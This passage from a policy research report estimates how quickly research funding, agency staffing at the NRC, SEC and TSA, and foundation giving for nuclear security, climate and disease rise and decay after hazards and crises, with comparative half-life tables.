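| US civilian biodefence, wide count | Under 1 year | 4 years | About 9 | 34 years | 6–7 in FY2013 |
| AIDS research at the NIH | 2 years | About 23 years | No baseline | About 30 years | No baseline |

The residual levels use a flat baseline in inflation-adjusted money. No ratio can be calculated for AIDS, because there was no earlier spending, or for vaccine grants, because the sources do not include what funders spent before the outbreaks.

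Inflation explains the longest half-lives. The figures in the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) imply that the cost of medical research rose by about 2.9% a year between FY2003 and FY2026. At that rate, a budget fixed in cash terms would lose half its value in 24 years, and it would take somewhat longer at the lower inflation rate for consumer goods. After their peaks, the biodefence and AIDS research budgets look like ones that Congress stopped changing. The hospital and state grants and the US energy budget fell faster than inflation alone would explain, so somebody must have decided to cut them.

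### Emergency supplements and regular budgets

Congress can raise an agency's annual budget or pass a supplement, a separate law that provides money once. The responses to H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika depended mostly on supplements because the government did not invoke the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security*. In FY2019 Congress put $50 million into a standing reserve for infectious diseases, less than 5% of the Zika supplement, which was the smallest of the three supplements.

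Regular budgets and supplements differ most when legislators do nothing. A regular budget tends to continue at about last year's level, as punctuated equilibrium theory would predict, while a supplement runs out unless renewed.

Congress funded the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of FY2025 by extending the previous year's amounts, so nearly every part of the agency kept its budget. The exception was a temporary account for research on the brain, precision medicine and other subjects, which fell by 69%, from $407 million to $127 million, because a 2016 law had fixed its yearly amounts in advance. For FY2026, the President asked Congress to cut the NIH's budget by 40.6%, but Congress raised it by 1.0%.

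Two large increases in NIH funding can be compared over a longer period. Congress doubled the agency's regular budget between FY1998 and FY2003, and in FY2026 that budget was still worth about 90% of its FY2003 peak. The 2009 stimulus law gave the NIH a one-time sum of more than $10 billion, equal to a third of its regular budget. Two years later the regular budget fell. Neither increase was a response to a hazard, but both went to the same agency and largely the same researchers, so comparing them is fairer than comparing energy with vaccines.

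Most of the eight series fit this pattern. Coronavirus and mpox vaccine grants came largely from emergency programmes and halved within a year. Regular budgets took 8 to 34 years to halve, and the source of the money cannot explain that variation.

The contrast may also come partly from how the half-lives were measured. The two short ones are based on counts of new grants, and the long ones mostly on appropriations. New grants can stop while appropriations hold, as happened at the National Science Foundation in FY2026. Fleming and colleagues also found that influenza vaccine grants shrank over the same period as coronavirus grants, although influenza returns every year and has regular funding. Either funders were cutting vaccine research in general, or the database is less complete for recent years. Counting new AIDS research grants in the same database would help show which, because the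 field's regular budget should have kept their number fairly steady.

### Whether the hazard continued

It would be reasonable for funding to last as long as the hazard does. Energy fits this pattern, because oil became cheaper in the 1980s and shortages seemed less likely. AIDS fits less well, because the rise in funding slowed while the epidemic was still growing.

Research funding doesn't always follow new emergencies. The WHO declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, after a new strain spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but vaccine grants fell by 60% the following year. Biodefence funding barely declined for a decade after the anthrax letters, even though no attack on that scale followed in the United States.

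The fall in funding for coronavirus vaccine research is harder to judge because the virus remained but less work was left to do. The first vaccines still protect most people against severe illness, and manufacturers have shown they can update them quickly. Another vaccine project is therefore worth less, so part of the fall was probably sensible. AIDS researchers, by contrast, still have no vaccine. The amount of work left may predict funding better than whether the hazard remains, though it can't explain the steady funding for biodefence.

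In 1991 the Institute of Medicine noted a general feeling that the AIDS problem was receding, and some observers wanted to freeze or cut the research budget. But NIH funding for AIDS research more than tripled over the next twelve years, before adjusting for inflation, so public perception doesn't explain the trend. By then the NIH budget as a whole was also growing quickly.

### Whether a permanent office held the money

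There is only weak evidence that giving a cause its own office keeps the money coming after public interest fades, though supporters often ask for one. The US Department of Energy took over the government's energy research in 1977, and its energy technology budget fell by about 80% over the next two decades. The state and hospital preparedness grants also belonged to permanent federal agencies, and both shrank.

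A 1993 law gave the NIH's Office of AIDS Research the power to plan and pay for the whole AIDS research programme. AIDS research funding rose by 21% in FY1994, but a wider political push is a more likely cause than the office, because funding for AIDS care, which the office did not control, rose by 56% in the same year. Congress gave the office its own appropriation for FY1995 only, then went back to funding each institute directly. AIDS research funding kept growing at 6% or 7% a year for the next three years, and the directors of the NIH and the office still decided how much each institute should spend on AIDS.

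An office may influence what a budget pays for more than how large the budget is. After inflation, American energy efficiency research now receives about two and a half times as much money as in 1978, although the total energy technology budget is still smaller than it was then.

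## How agency staffing responds

After an event, an agency's staff usually grows by much less than its budget. How long the staff increase lasts varies a lot, and seems to depend on the work the new people do and on who pays them.

### Nuclear inspectors after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, had asked Congress for 2,896 permanent posts for fiscal year 1980. In an appeal against cuts to that request, the NRC wrote that a House subcommittee wanted to allow only 2,788.

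By September, Congress had added 100 posts to keep reactor licensing going and 146 for inspectors based at the plants, according to a budget letter from the NRC (1979). The commission wanted another 83, which would have brought the total to 3,117 posts. Subtracting all three additions leaves 2,788, which is the best baseline. By the following spring, the NRC had reduced its request from 83 posts to 60, and a House committee allowed 32.

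In January 1981 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (1981) set a ceiling of 3,336 permanent staff for that September and 3,366 for FY1982, but a hiring limit still held the actual number at 3,267. The table's later figures come mostly from the NRC's *Project Aim 2020*, a review of the agency's size, and its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The FY2016 figure comes from Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017).

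| Fiscal year | Permanent full-time staff | All staff (FTE) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2,788 | – | Plan without the added posts |
| 1980 | 3,034 | – | With the first 246 added posts |
| 1982 | 3,366 | 3,459 | Ceiling |
| 2005 | – | 3,061 | Budget |
| 2011 | – | 3,931 | Budget |
| 2016 | – | 3,615 | Budget |
| 2018 | – | 3,186 | Budget |
| 2025 | – | 2,809 | Actual |
| 2027 | – | 2,606 | Request |

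NRC staffing peaked at only about 1.2 times its baseline after the 1979 accident, compared with about nine times for US civilian biodefence funding after 2001. But the increase in staff faded slowly. If the baseline for total staff was about 2,870, roughly a third of the increase remained in FY2005, which gives a half-life of about 14 years. This is an upper limit, because some of the 2005 staff had joined for security work after September 2001, and the NRC would probably have grown anyway as the number of US reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 104.

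Research money fell much faster than staffing. The NRC's chairman told the Senate in the late 1990s that the research budget had shrunk by about 80% in 17 years, or by half roughly every seven years. The NRC's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1984/85* (1983) already projected that research money would fall by 12% between FY1982 and FY1985 and the staff who license reactors by 4%, with the agency's total spending on salaries and benefits rising slightly. Managers facing a smaller budget can let a research contract lapse more easily than they can dismiss an engineer.

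The NRC's largest staff increase came between FY2005 and FY2011, when it added 870 people (28%), mainly because it expected applications for 29 new reactors. The increase had little to do with an accident, and most of the reactors never went ahead. By FY2018 only about 125 of the extra posts remained, a half-life of about two and a half years. (Exchange Monitor's *NRC update senate panel cites declining staff levels* puts the peak above 4,000, which would make the fall slightly steeper.) By contrast, the staff increase that followed an accident lasted for decades.

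The March 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, gave the NRC a lot of new work, but its staff shrank by 8% over the next five years. Existing employees seem to have done the work. A regulator that is already large may therefore respond to an event without a surge in staff.

### A yearly record from the financial regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, deals with fraud rather than physical danger, but its staffing is much better documented. Its *Full-Time Equivalents History* (2018) gives both authorised and actual staff for nearly every year since 1995.

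The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after an accounting fraud, and in July 2002 Congress passed a law tightening financial reporting. The SEC's authorised staff rose by 330 in FY2003, but its actual staff rose by only 51. Actual staff rose by 490 the next year and peaked at 3,851 in FY2005, about 1.2 times the earlier trend, which is close to the NRC's ratio after Three Mile Island.

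The decline was quick this time. Staff numbers fell to 3,465 by FY2007, and the excess over the trend fell by 63% in two years, a half-life of 1.4 years. With a flat baseline, the half-life is 2.5 years. Two years of decline are too few for a firm estimate, and after the 2008 financial crisis, changes in staffing can no longer be attributed to the earlier surge alone.

After that crisis the SEC's staff grew from 3,511 in FY2008 to 4,616 in FY2017, fell about 6% over the next two years, and then reached 4,673 in FY2023. A 2010 law had given the agency lasting new duties, such as supervising advisers to hedge funds. But the 2002 law had also created lasting duties, so duties alone can't explain why one increase faded and the other didn't. Financial markets also grew a lot after 2008, so some of the later hiring would probably have happened without a crisis.

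### Airport screeners, drilling inspectors and asteroid watchers

Congress responded fastest to the attacks of September 2001. That November it passed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and required federal employees to screen airline passengers and their bags, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security*. The law gave the agency one year to put these screeners in place. TSA hired tens of thousands of people in that time, found that it had too many, and announced in 2003 that it would cut about 6,000 screeners.

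The early surplus didn't lead to a long decline. In January 2025, TSA announced in its *2024 Year in Review* (2025) that it had the largest screening workforce in its history and had screened a record number of passengers in 2024. Staffing peaked 23 years after the attacks, and growth in air travel probably explains most of the later increase.

The offshore drilling regulator took longer to set up. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. The Interior Department began splitting up its old offshore agency within a month, but the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) did not open until October 2011, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016). The bureau's first headcount is a poor measure of new effort because it took over inspectors from the old agency.

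NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, nearly three years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. The meteor may not have been the cause, since Congress had set NASA targets for finding asteroids years earlier. The office has a handful of staff, so a single departure would be a large percentage cut.

| Body | Event | Legal or organisational change | Posts mostly filled | Peak | Later figure |
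|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | March 1979 | New posts by September 1979 | 1981 | 3,366 (FY1982 ceiling) | 2,809 in FY2025 |
| SEC | December 2001 | July 2002 | FY2004 | 3,851 in FY2005 | 3,465 in FY2007 |
| TSA | September 2001 | November 2001 | Late 2002 | Record screening workforce in 2024 | About 65,000 employees in April 2026 |
| BSEE | April 2010 | May 2010 and October 2011 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

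The NRC's row covers permanent full-time staff up to 1982 and all staff after that.

### Why hiring runs late

Passing a law is often the quickest step, while hiring specialists is slow. GAO found that the Interior Department generally took more than 120 days to hire petroleum engineers and inspectors, compared with the government's target of 80. In a later review, GAO attributed the department's hiring difficulties to the slow process and to pay below what the industry offers. Interior began paying special salary rates to some of these staff in FY2012, about two years after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

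New recruits then need training, and sometimes a security clearance, which every NRC employee must have. The NRC's programme for new safety staff lasts two years, according to Workforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission aggressively expands headcount*. Even airport screeners need months to prepare. On 25 March 2026, the official running TSA told Congress that anyone hired then would not be ready for the football World Cup on 11 June, 11 weeks later, according to Axios' *TSA staffing crisis escalates as agents quit, stay home* (2026).

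An agency also has to replace the people who leave. The NRC hired 1,332 people from 2006 to 2008 but lost about 200 a year, so nearly half of its recruits filled existing gaps. Turnover was once higher at TSA. Everett Kelley (2026), who leads the union representing screeners, told Congress that 17.1% of them left in 2022 and 8.6% in 2024, after a pay rise. At the 2022 rate, TSA would have to hire about 8,500 people a year to keep a workforce of 50,000 screeners the same size. Kelley's union had campaigned for the pay rise, so he has a reason to credit it with the improvement.

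An agency can also grow too fast to use its new people well. In 1979 the NRC told the White House that meeting a 1983 target for nuclear waste rules would require faster growth than its staff and contractors could absorb. It asked for a slower increase, which would mean missing the target.

An agency can start work on a hazard before new staff arrive. In the days and weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC moved people from other programmes to work on it, and it redirected $12 million of that year's research money. Congress approved 100 new licensing posts to replace the people who had moved. Until those recruits could start, the NRC borrowed staff from government laboratories for about 15 person-years of work. Headcount therefore rose later than effort did, and part of the rise was in licensing rather than accident work.

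### What keeps staff in place

A law that requires an agency to do a particular task limits how far it can cut staff. A 2005 law requires the NRC to test the security of every nuclear plant at least once every three years, with exercises that simulate an armed attack. After Deepwater Horizon, BSEE required its inspectors to be present when drilling crews tested blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. According to BSEE's *Reforms since the Deepwater Horizon Tragedy*, inspectors had watched 169 such tests since October 2010. An agency can meet such a requirement with fewer people by working faster or less thoroughly, but it can't drop the task.

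Civil-service rules make dismissing permanent staff slow and expensive, so agencies usually shrink by not replacing people who leave. Staffing therefore declines gradually unless many people leave at once.

Industry fees can't explain why the staff the NRC gained after the accident stayed through the 1980s. The NRC now recovers about 84% of its budget from the companies it regulates, so its staff cost taxpayers little. But in FY1981, when those staff were new, it expected only $13 million in fees, about 3% of its budget, and that money went to the Treasury, according to the NRC's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981* (1980).

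Fees from the industry may later have helped to shrink the NRC, because they link its size to how much work the industry brings. The NRC proposed to cut staff partly because a utility cancelled two reactors in South Carolina in 2017, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 11 No. 7*. The companies that pay the fees also have a reason to object to a large regulator. Power Magazine reported a Texas congressman's complaint that NRC headcount had grown by 21% since 2005 while its workload had fallen by about 38%. The workload figure was his own weighted average, and different weights could change it a lot.

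### The federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce in 2025. The NRC lost 335 people and hired 105 in FY2025, compared with 211 and 279 the year before. It expected a further net loss of 160 in FY2026, which would bring the two-year net loss to about 14% of its staff. More than half of the change in net staffing between FY2024 and FY2025 came from reduced hiring, which civil-service protection does not prevent.

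The NRC's own budget lines allow a comparison between staff who work on the hazard and other staff.

| NRC staff (FTE) | FY2025 budget | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of operating reactors | 1,498 | 1,276 | −15% |
| Nuclear materials and waste safety | 477 | 419 | −12% |
| Corporate support | 588 | 542 | −8% |
| New reactors | 294 | 306 | +4% |
| Whole agency | 2,921 | 2,606 | −11% |

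Under the NRC's FY2027 request, staff who oversee existing plants, the work Three Mile Island had expanded, would shrink about twice as fast as administrative staff, while staff who license new reactors would grow. This matches an executive order that told the agency to reduce its staff, with a possible exception for new-reactor licensing, as the NRC acknowledged in answers to Congress in 2025. The agency attributes part of the planned reduction to faster reviews and inspections. If so, its work would shrink less than its staff. Congress may refuse the request, as it refused the proposed cut at the NIH a year earlier.

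TSA's FY2027 plan proposes a cut of similar size, removing 8,385 positions, or about 14%, according to the Washington Examiner's *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget* (2026). Two government shutdowns had already driven some screeners out. The administration also wants private companies to do more of the screening, which could sharply reduce TSA's headcount with little change in the number of people checking bags.

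In both agencies, a legal duty has kept the work going but has not protected staffing levels. Like the administration's cuts to infectious disease research, these cuts are a poor test of whether concern about a hazard fades with time.

### What a headcount leaves out

Agency headcounts leave out contractors, who can do most of an agency's work. In its FY1981 budget, the NRC planned to spend $274 million on outside research and technical support and $124 million on its own employees' pay and benefits. Between FY1979 and FY1981, spending on outside work was due to rise by 47% and pay and benefits by 33%, before adjusting for inflation, so the headcount understates the response to Three Mile Island. A headcount would also leave out nearly all of NASA's work on asteroids. Universities run most of the telescope surveys that NASA pays for, and a Johns Hopkins laboratory built and operated the spacecraft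 that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022.

Some increases in agency staff only transfer existing jobs or workers. Airlines had paid private firms to screen passengers before 2001, so part of TSA's workforce replaced people who already did the job. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 by combining 22 existing agencies, and nearly all of its first employees already worked for the government. Counts of new and replaced organisations, like those of Peters and Hogwood, can also make transfers look like growth.

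Headcounts also don't measure how well staff do their work or how strictly they enforce the rules. GAO found that BSEE still had weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement nearly six years after the oil spill. The bureau granted companies more than 1,700 exemptions from its main rule on controlling wells in the 20 months after the rule took effect in 2016, according to E&E News' *‘Broken’ Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*.

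Leaders may also struggle to direct a large staff towards a new hazard. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) traced how federal agencies dealt with terrorism before and after 2001. The Department of Homeland Security concentrated decisions about terrorism at the top, which should have given its leaders more control, but they could attend to only so much at once, and this limited how far they could steer the rest of the department.

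## How philanthropic money responds

Foundations can respond to a hazard faster than governments, and they can stop funding work on it whenever their boards choose. But in the records on nuclear weapons, climate change and infectious disease, they have rarely been the first to give large sums. Some have kept giving for decades, and the best-documented withdrawals had little to do with any change in the hazard.

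### Nuclear security

Three of the main American funders of work on nuclear weapons began funding it within a few years of each other, when Cold War tension was high. Ploughshares Fund began in 1981, the Carnegie Corporation of New York started its nuclear programme in 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation followed in 1984 (Longley, 2020, *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*). All three were still making nuclear grants in 2020, about thirty years after the Cold War ended. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* reports that the foundation made nearly 2,000 such grants, worth roughly $550 million in total.

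Foundations acted before governments at least once. In the early 1990s Carnegie paid for projects whose ideas led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the US government paid to secure and destroy weapons in former Soviet states. This account comes from funders, who have a reason to claim the credit, but the order of events is plausible. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts philanthropic giving to reduce nuclear risk at about $45 million a year, and US government spending on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction at about $2.3 billion.

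Yearly totals come mainly from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations. Its *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010) covers weapons control, which was mostly nuclear. The 2016 and 2019 editions of the *Peace and Security Funding Index*, which the group produced with Foundation Center, a compiler of grant records now called Candid, list nuclear issues separately. Longley gives the index's figure for 2018. The last column of the table comes from a weaker source, the forecasting-site question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, whose totals seem to come from a later reading of the same database.

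| Year of grants | Published count, $ million | Later reading, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 40.1 | – |
| 2009 | 35.5 | – |
| 2013 | 29.8 | – |
| 2016 | – | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 48.1 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 37 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | – | 49.8 |
| 2020 | – | 33.5 |
| 2021 | – | 27.2 |

The last column looks like a surge that peaked in 2018 and faded with a half-life of 1.9 years. There are two better explanations for this than a response to the 2017 crisis over North Korea's missile tests.

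First, the database fills up slowly. Longley's figure for 2018, published in October 2020, was $37 million. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (Kit, 2022) put it at $51.9 million by March 2022, and the figure in the forecasting question is $83.7 million. If the 2021 figure eventually grew by the same proportion, it would reach about $62 million, and the half-life after 2018 would be 6.7 years. Some of the gap may instead come from wider definitions or from double counting when one foundation gives to another.

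The second is the timing of MacArthur's grants. Kit reports that MacArthur gave 54% of that $51.9 million total for 2018, or about $28 million. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, puts the foundation's average for 2014 to 2020 at about $15 million a year. MacArthur gives multi-year grants, so a high total in one year is weak evidence of how worried anyone was.

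The MacArthur Foundation had set up its latest nuclear programme to run for a limited time. According to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to end the programme, made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and planned its last payments for the end of 2023. The public learned of the decision in mid-2021, so an analyst could date the exit to any of four years. Closing grants make exits even harder to date. The Ford Foundation announced in spring 2009 that it was ending its international security programme, but its weapons-control grants rose by 22% that year.

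In February 2022, four months before the MacArthur Foundation's final decisions, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The foundation still went ahead with its exit. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, which covers the $30 million it gave out on leaving, acknowledges that the programme "ended at a sensitive moment".

Other funders did not quickly make up the difference. Toma estimated in June 2022 that foundations gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, and that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* put the gap at over $7 million. Both estimates assumed new giving from Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants on behalf of donors. Toma expected this giving to be around $10 million a year. Much of it was to come from a fund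 financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The next month, Longview added a note to Kit's announcement saying that the amount was still to be decided while it looked for new funders.

Longview's current estimate of $45 million a year is close to Toma's $47 million, so there is no sign of a surge after the invasion. Adjusted for inflation, giving has probably fallen. The comparison is rough, because Longview does not date its figure and may have used some of the same data as Toma.

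The clearest new effort is a joint fund, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced in 2025 with Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and another funder. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects that share $5.44 million, chosen from nearly 500 applications. The awards came almost four years after the invasion, and some of the money might have gone to nuclear work anyway. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total for promising proposals at more than $68 million, of which the consortium could fund about 8%.

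### Climate change

Climate giving has grown for most of the past two decades and has not yet peaked, so its half-life cannot yet be measured. According to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024), the report's first edition, in 2020, was the first worldwide count of giving to cut emissions. Figures for earlier years are patchy. The Peace and Security Funders Group quotes a total of $897 million in climate grants by US foundations in 2008.

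Foundations gave $4.8 billion for climate work in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Grew by 20% Last Year* (2024). That was nearly three times as much as in 2019, which implies about $1.7 billion that year. If giving in 2015, when governments agreed the Paris climate treaty, was between the 2008 and 2019 levels, then giving in 2024 was three and a half to seven times the 2015 level.

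Foundation giving rose by about 6% a year between 2008 and 2019 and by about 30% a year between 2019 and 2023, so most of the growth came late. Two later events fit the timing better than a four-year lag after the Paris Agreement, though such a lag is possible. The school strikes of 2018 and 2019 had raised public concern, and in February 2020 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, pledged $10 billion to a climate fund over ten years. Spread evenly, that pledge would account for about a third of the growth from 2019 to 2023. Public spending on energy research in the IEA's member countries started rising again a little earlier, after 2016.

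| Year | Foundations, $ billion | Foundations and individuals, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.2 | 7.8–12.8 |
| 2023 | 4.8 | 9.3–15.8 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 11.7–18.4 |

The ranges are wide because individuals' gifts are much harder to count than foundations' grants. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) reports that climate's share of all philanthropy first passed 2% in 2024, reaching about 2.1%. That figure seems to come from the top of the range. *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding* (Beasley, 2023) gives worldwide giving as $811 billion in 2022, and the Chronicle reports that it grew by 10% in 2023. On a total of about $890 billion, climate's share in 2024 was between 1.3% and 2.1%. The same calculation for 2022 gives 1.0% to 1.6%, so the share has risen whichever end of the range is right.

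Climate giving grew by 14% in 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Less Than 2 Percent of Global Giving Goes to Curb Climate Change* (2021), so the pandemic did not reduce it overall. In 2022, another bad year, individuals gave less to climate causes while foundations gave 12% more, leaving the total flat, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023).

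In *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, Menon and Dooley (2026) report early signs that giving held steady or rose in 2025, when the US government was cutting research and foreign aid. The signs come from surveys and interviews. Menon and Dooley both work for ClimateWorks, which is funded by large climate donors. Menon also reports that foundation giving grew 30% in 2024, which implies a 2023 total of $4.6 billion. The previous edition gave $4.8 billion, so ClimateWorks has probably revised the 2023 figure.

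### Outbreaks and neglected diseases

Foundations seem to respond to outbreaks at the same time as governments or later. Policy Cures Research's *Amidst COVID-19, Disease X looms and more cross-cutting R&D funds needed* (2020) covers research funding from all sources, 61% of it from the US government. Spending on Zika rose from $6 million in 2015 to $243 million in 2017 and then started to fall. Spending on Ebola rose with the West African epidemic, fell as the epidemic waned, and stopped falling in 2018 when a new outbreak began.

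Major philanthropic funders and governments other than the United States raised their commitments in 2017 and 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic had ended. In 2017, two to three years after the WHO declared the emergency, governments and foundations also set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which pays for vaccines against diseases that might cause the next epidemic. The lag is uncertain because these totals do not show foundations' money year by year, and the coronavirus vaccine grants that halved every nine months also combine government and charity money.

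Philanthropic funding is best documented for research on neglected diseases, such as malaria and tuberculosis. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) uses an annual survey of funders that began in 2007. It found that philanthropic money rose by $125 million in 2023 to $929 million, its highest since 2008 and the second highest on record. Government money fell by $103 million that year, to its lowest level since 2015.

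The Gates Foundation supplied 83% of the philanthropic total, or about $770 million, and the rise was also a rebound from a fall the year before, so the increase may not mean that foundations in general were stepping in where governments had cut back. Some funding changes in the survey reflect the progress of research more than changes in the hazard. Impact Global Health links increases to promising products, such as a new tuberculosis vaccine, entering expensive late-stage trials. It links cuts to the success of malaria vaccine trials and the failure of HIV vaccine trials.

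Development assistance for health fell faster after its peak than philanthropic research money for neglected diseases did. This aid, which comes mostly from governments and pays for treatment and prevention more than research, peaked at about $80 billion in 2021, during the pandemic, and had fallen by more than half by 2025. The philanthropic money was still close to its 2008 record fifteen years later. Much of the aid was cut deliberately, as were budgets at US agencies recently, so the drop is a poor measure of fading concern.

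### How compilers count

Compilers of American giving rely on tax filings and on grant lists that foundations send them. The 2016 edition of the Peace and Security Funding Index covered grants from 2013, and the 2019 edition covered 2017, so a surge in nuclear giving this year might not show up in the index until 2028 or 2029. Surveys are faster. Impact Global Health published its 2023 figures after 13 months, and ClimateWorks published its 2024 figures after about 18. The index's delay also causes mistakes. Longley gives $435 million as peace and security giving "in 2019", but that is the 2017 total from the 2019 edition.

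The index counts the full value of a grant under every issue it touches, so a grant for both nuclear policy and diplomacy makes each field look larger. In 2013 the five main categories added up to 26% more than foundations gave. Vague grant descriptions make fields look smaller. Most of the grants that year ended up in categories labelled "Other", which could easily include nuclear work.

These choices help explain why estimates for the same field differ. GiveWell's *Nuclear security* put nuclear giving by major US foundations at about $30 million a year, while a firm that evaluated MacArthur's programme described an $81 million field, according to Kit. Estimates differ even for MacArthur's giving after 2015, which was about $17 million a year based on the foundation's total and around $20 million based on Longley.

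*Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, says that less than 1% of the previous year's peace and security funding went to nuclear issues. In 2017 the share was 11%. A drop that large is hard to believe, and the writer probably used data from a year for which few foundations had yet reported.

Surveys are also hard to compare over time because their respondents change. Reported research funding for neglected diseases fell by $29 million in 2023, but the fall was $70 million after Impact Global Health adjusted for new participants.

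### A handful of funders

Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* reports that grantees thought the nuclear field faced the worst problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving, partly because it has so few funders. Having so few funders also makes the field hard to measure.

A simple way to describe concentration is the effective number of funders. If each funder gives a share s of the total,

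effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of all the s²)

The effective number of funders equals the actual number when all of them give the same amount, and it is lower when a few give most of the money. In 2008 and 2009, 43 foundations made grants for weapons control, but the effective number was about eight. The Hewlett Foundation gave $500 million of the $897 million in US climate grants in 2008, so the effective number for climate that year was at most 3.2. For philanthropic research money on neglected diseases in 2023, it was at most 1.5.

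With so few funders, a half-life can be badly misleading even if the data are perfect. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of leaving each year and is not replaced, which gives a long-run half-life of 13.5 years. With 100 equal funders, giving falls by about 23% after five years, give or take four percentage points. With two, there is a 60% chance that giving stays the same, a 35% chance that it halves and a 5% chance that it stops. An analyst would report no decay, a half-life of five years or a complete collapse, although the funders' tendency to leave was the same in each case. Single decisions can also have a large effect on new giving, since one board can create a surge by making a large gift.

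Such a half-life describes what a few institutions did, so it should get much less weight than one from a field with many independent funders. A funding series is easier to interpret with its largest funder left out. For example, peace and security grants by US foundations fell by 11% from 2008 to 2009, during a recession. MacArthur's grants fell by 55%, because it had booked several large multi-year grants in 2008, while grants from all the other foundations rose by 3%.

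## The hazards compared: typical lag, size and decay

Twelve events, seven of them diseases, have series with usable figures. The ratios and residual levels below mostly assume a flat baseline at the pre-event level. Half-lives use the raw level, so they are upper limits. Older budgets are in constant prices. A dash means the published figures are too sparse to calculate a value.

| Type | Hazard, event and series | Time to peak (years) | Peak ratio | Half-life (years) | Residual level | Hazard since |
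|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | SARS, 2003 | 1 | – | 5–6 | – | Gone |
| Papers | H1N1 influenza, 2009 | 2 | – | – | – | Continues |
| Papers | Ebola, 2014 | 1–2 | 8 or more | 3–4.5 | – | Recurs |
| Papers | Zika, 2016 | 2 | – | – | – | Continues |
| Papers | COVID-19, 2020 | 1 | – | 1.7 | – | Continues, milder |
| Money | Oil shortage, 1973: IEA members' energy research | 7 | 2 | 22 | 1 (2002) | Eased |
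| Money | Oil shortage, 1973: US energy research | – | – | 8 | – | Eased |
| Money | AIDS, 1981: NIH research | 23 | – | 30 | – | Continues |
| Money | Anthrax letters, 2001: US civilian biodefence | 4 | 9 | 34 | 6–7 (FY2013) | No similar attack |
| Money | Anthrax letters, 2001: state grants | 4–5 | – | 8–11 | – | No similar attack |
| Money | Anthrax letters, 2001: hospital grants | 2 | – | 12 | – | No similar attack |
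| Money | Ebola, 2014: research worldwide | 1 | 17 or more | 4 | 10 or more (2018) | Recurs |
| Money | Ebola, 2014: US global health security | 1 | 3 | – | 1 (before COVID-19) | Recurs |
| Money | Zika, 2016: research worldwide | 1 | 40 | – | – | Continues |
| Money | COVID-19, 2020: vaccine grants | 0 | – | 0.8 | – | Continues, milder |
| Money | COVID-19, 2020: US global health security | 1 | 3.7 | 12 | 3.3 (FY2023) | Continues, milder |
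| Money | COVID-19, 2020: health aid | 1 | 1.7 | 4 | 0.8 (2025) | Continues, milder |
| Money | Mpox, 2022: vaccine grants | 1 | – | 0.8 | – | Continues |
| Money | Climate change, 2015: foundation grants | Not yet peaked | 3.5–7 so far | – | – | Continues |
| Staff | Reactor accident, 1979: NRC | 3 | 1.2 | 130 | 1.1 (FY2005) | No similar US accident |
| Staff | Accounting fraud, 2001: SEC | 3 | 1.2 | 13 | 1.1 (FY2007) | Continues |
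| Staff | Airliner attacks, 2001: TSA | 1, then a record in 2024 | – | No lasting fall | – | Continues |

Research money for Ebola rose from $178 million in 2014 to $594 million in 2015 and was about $360 million in 2018, according to *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X* (2020). A new outbreak had stopped the decline by then, so the estimated half-life of four years is probably too long.

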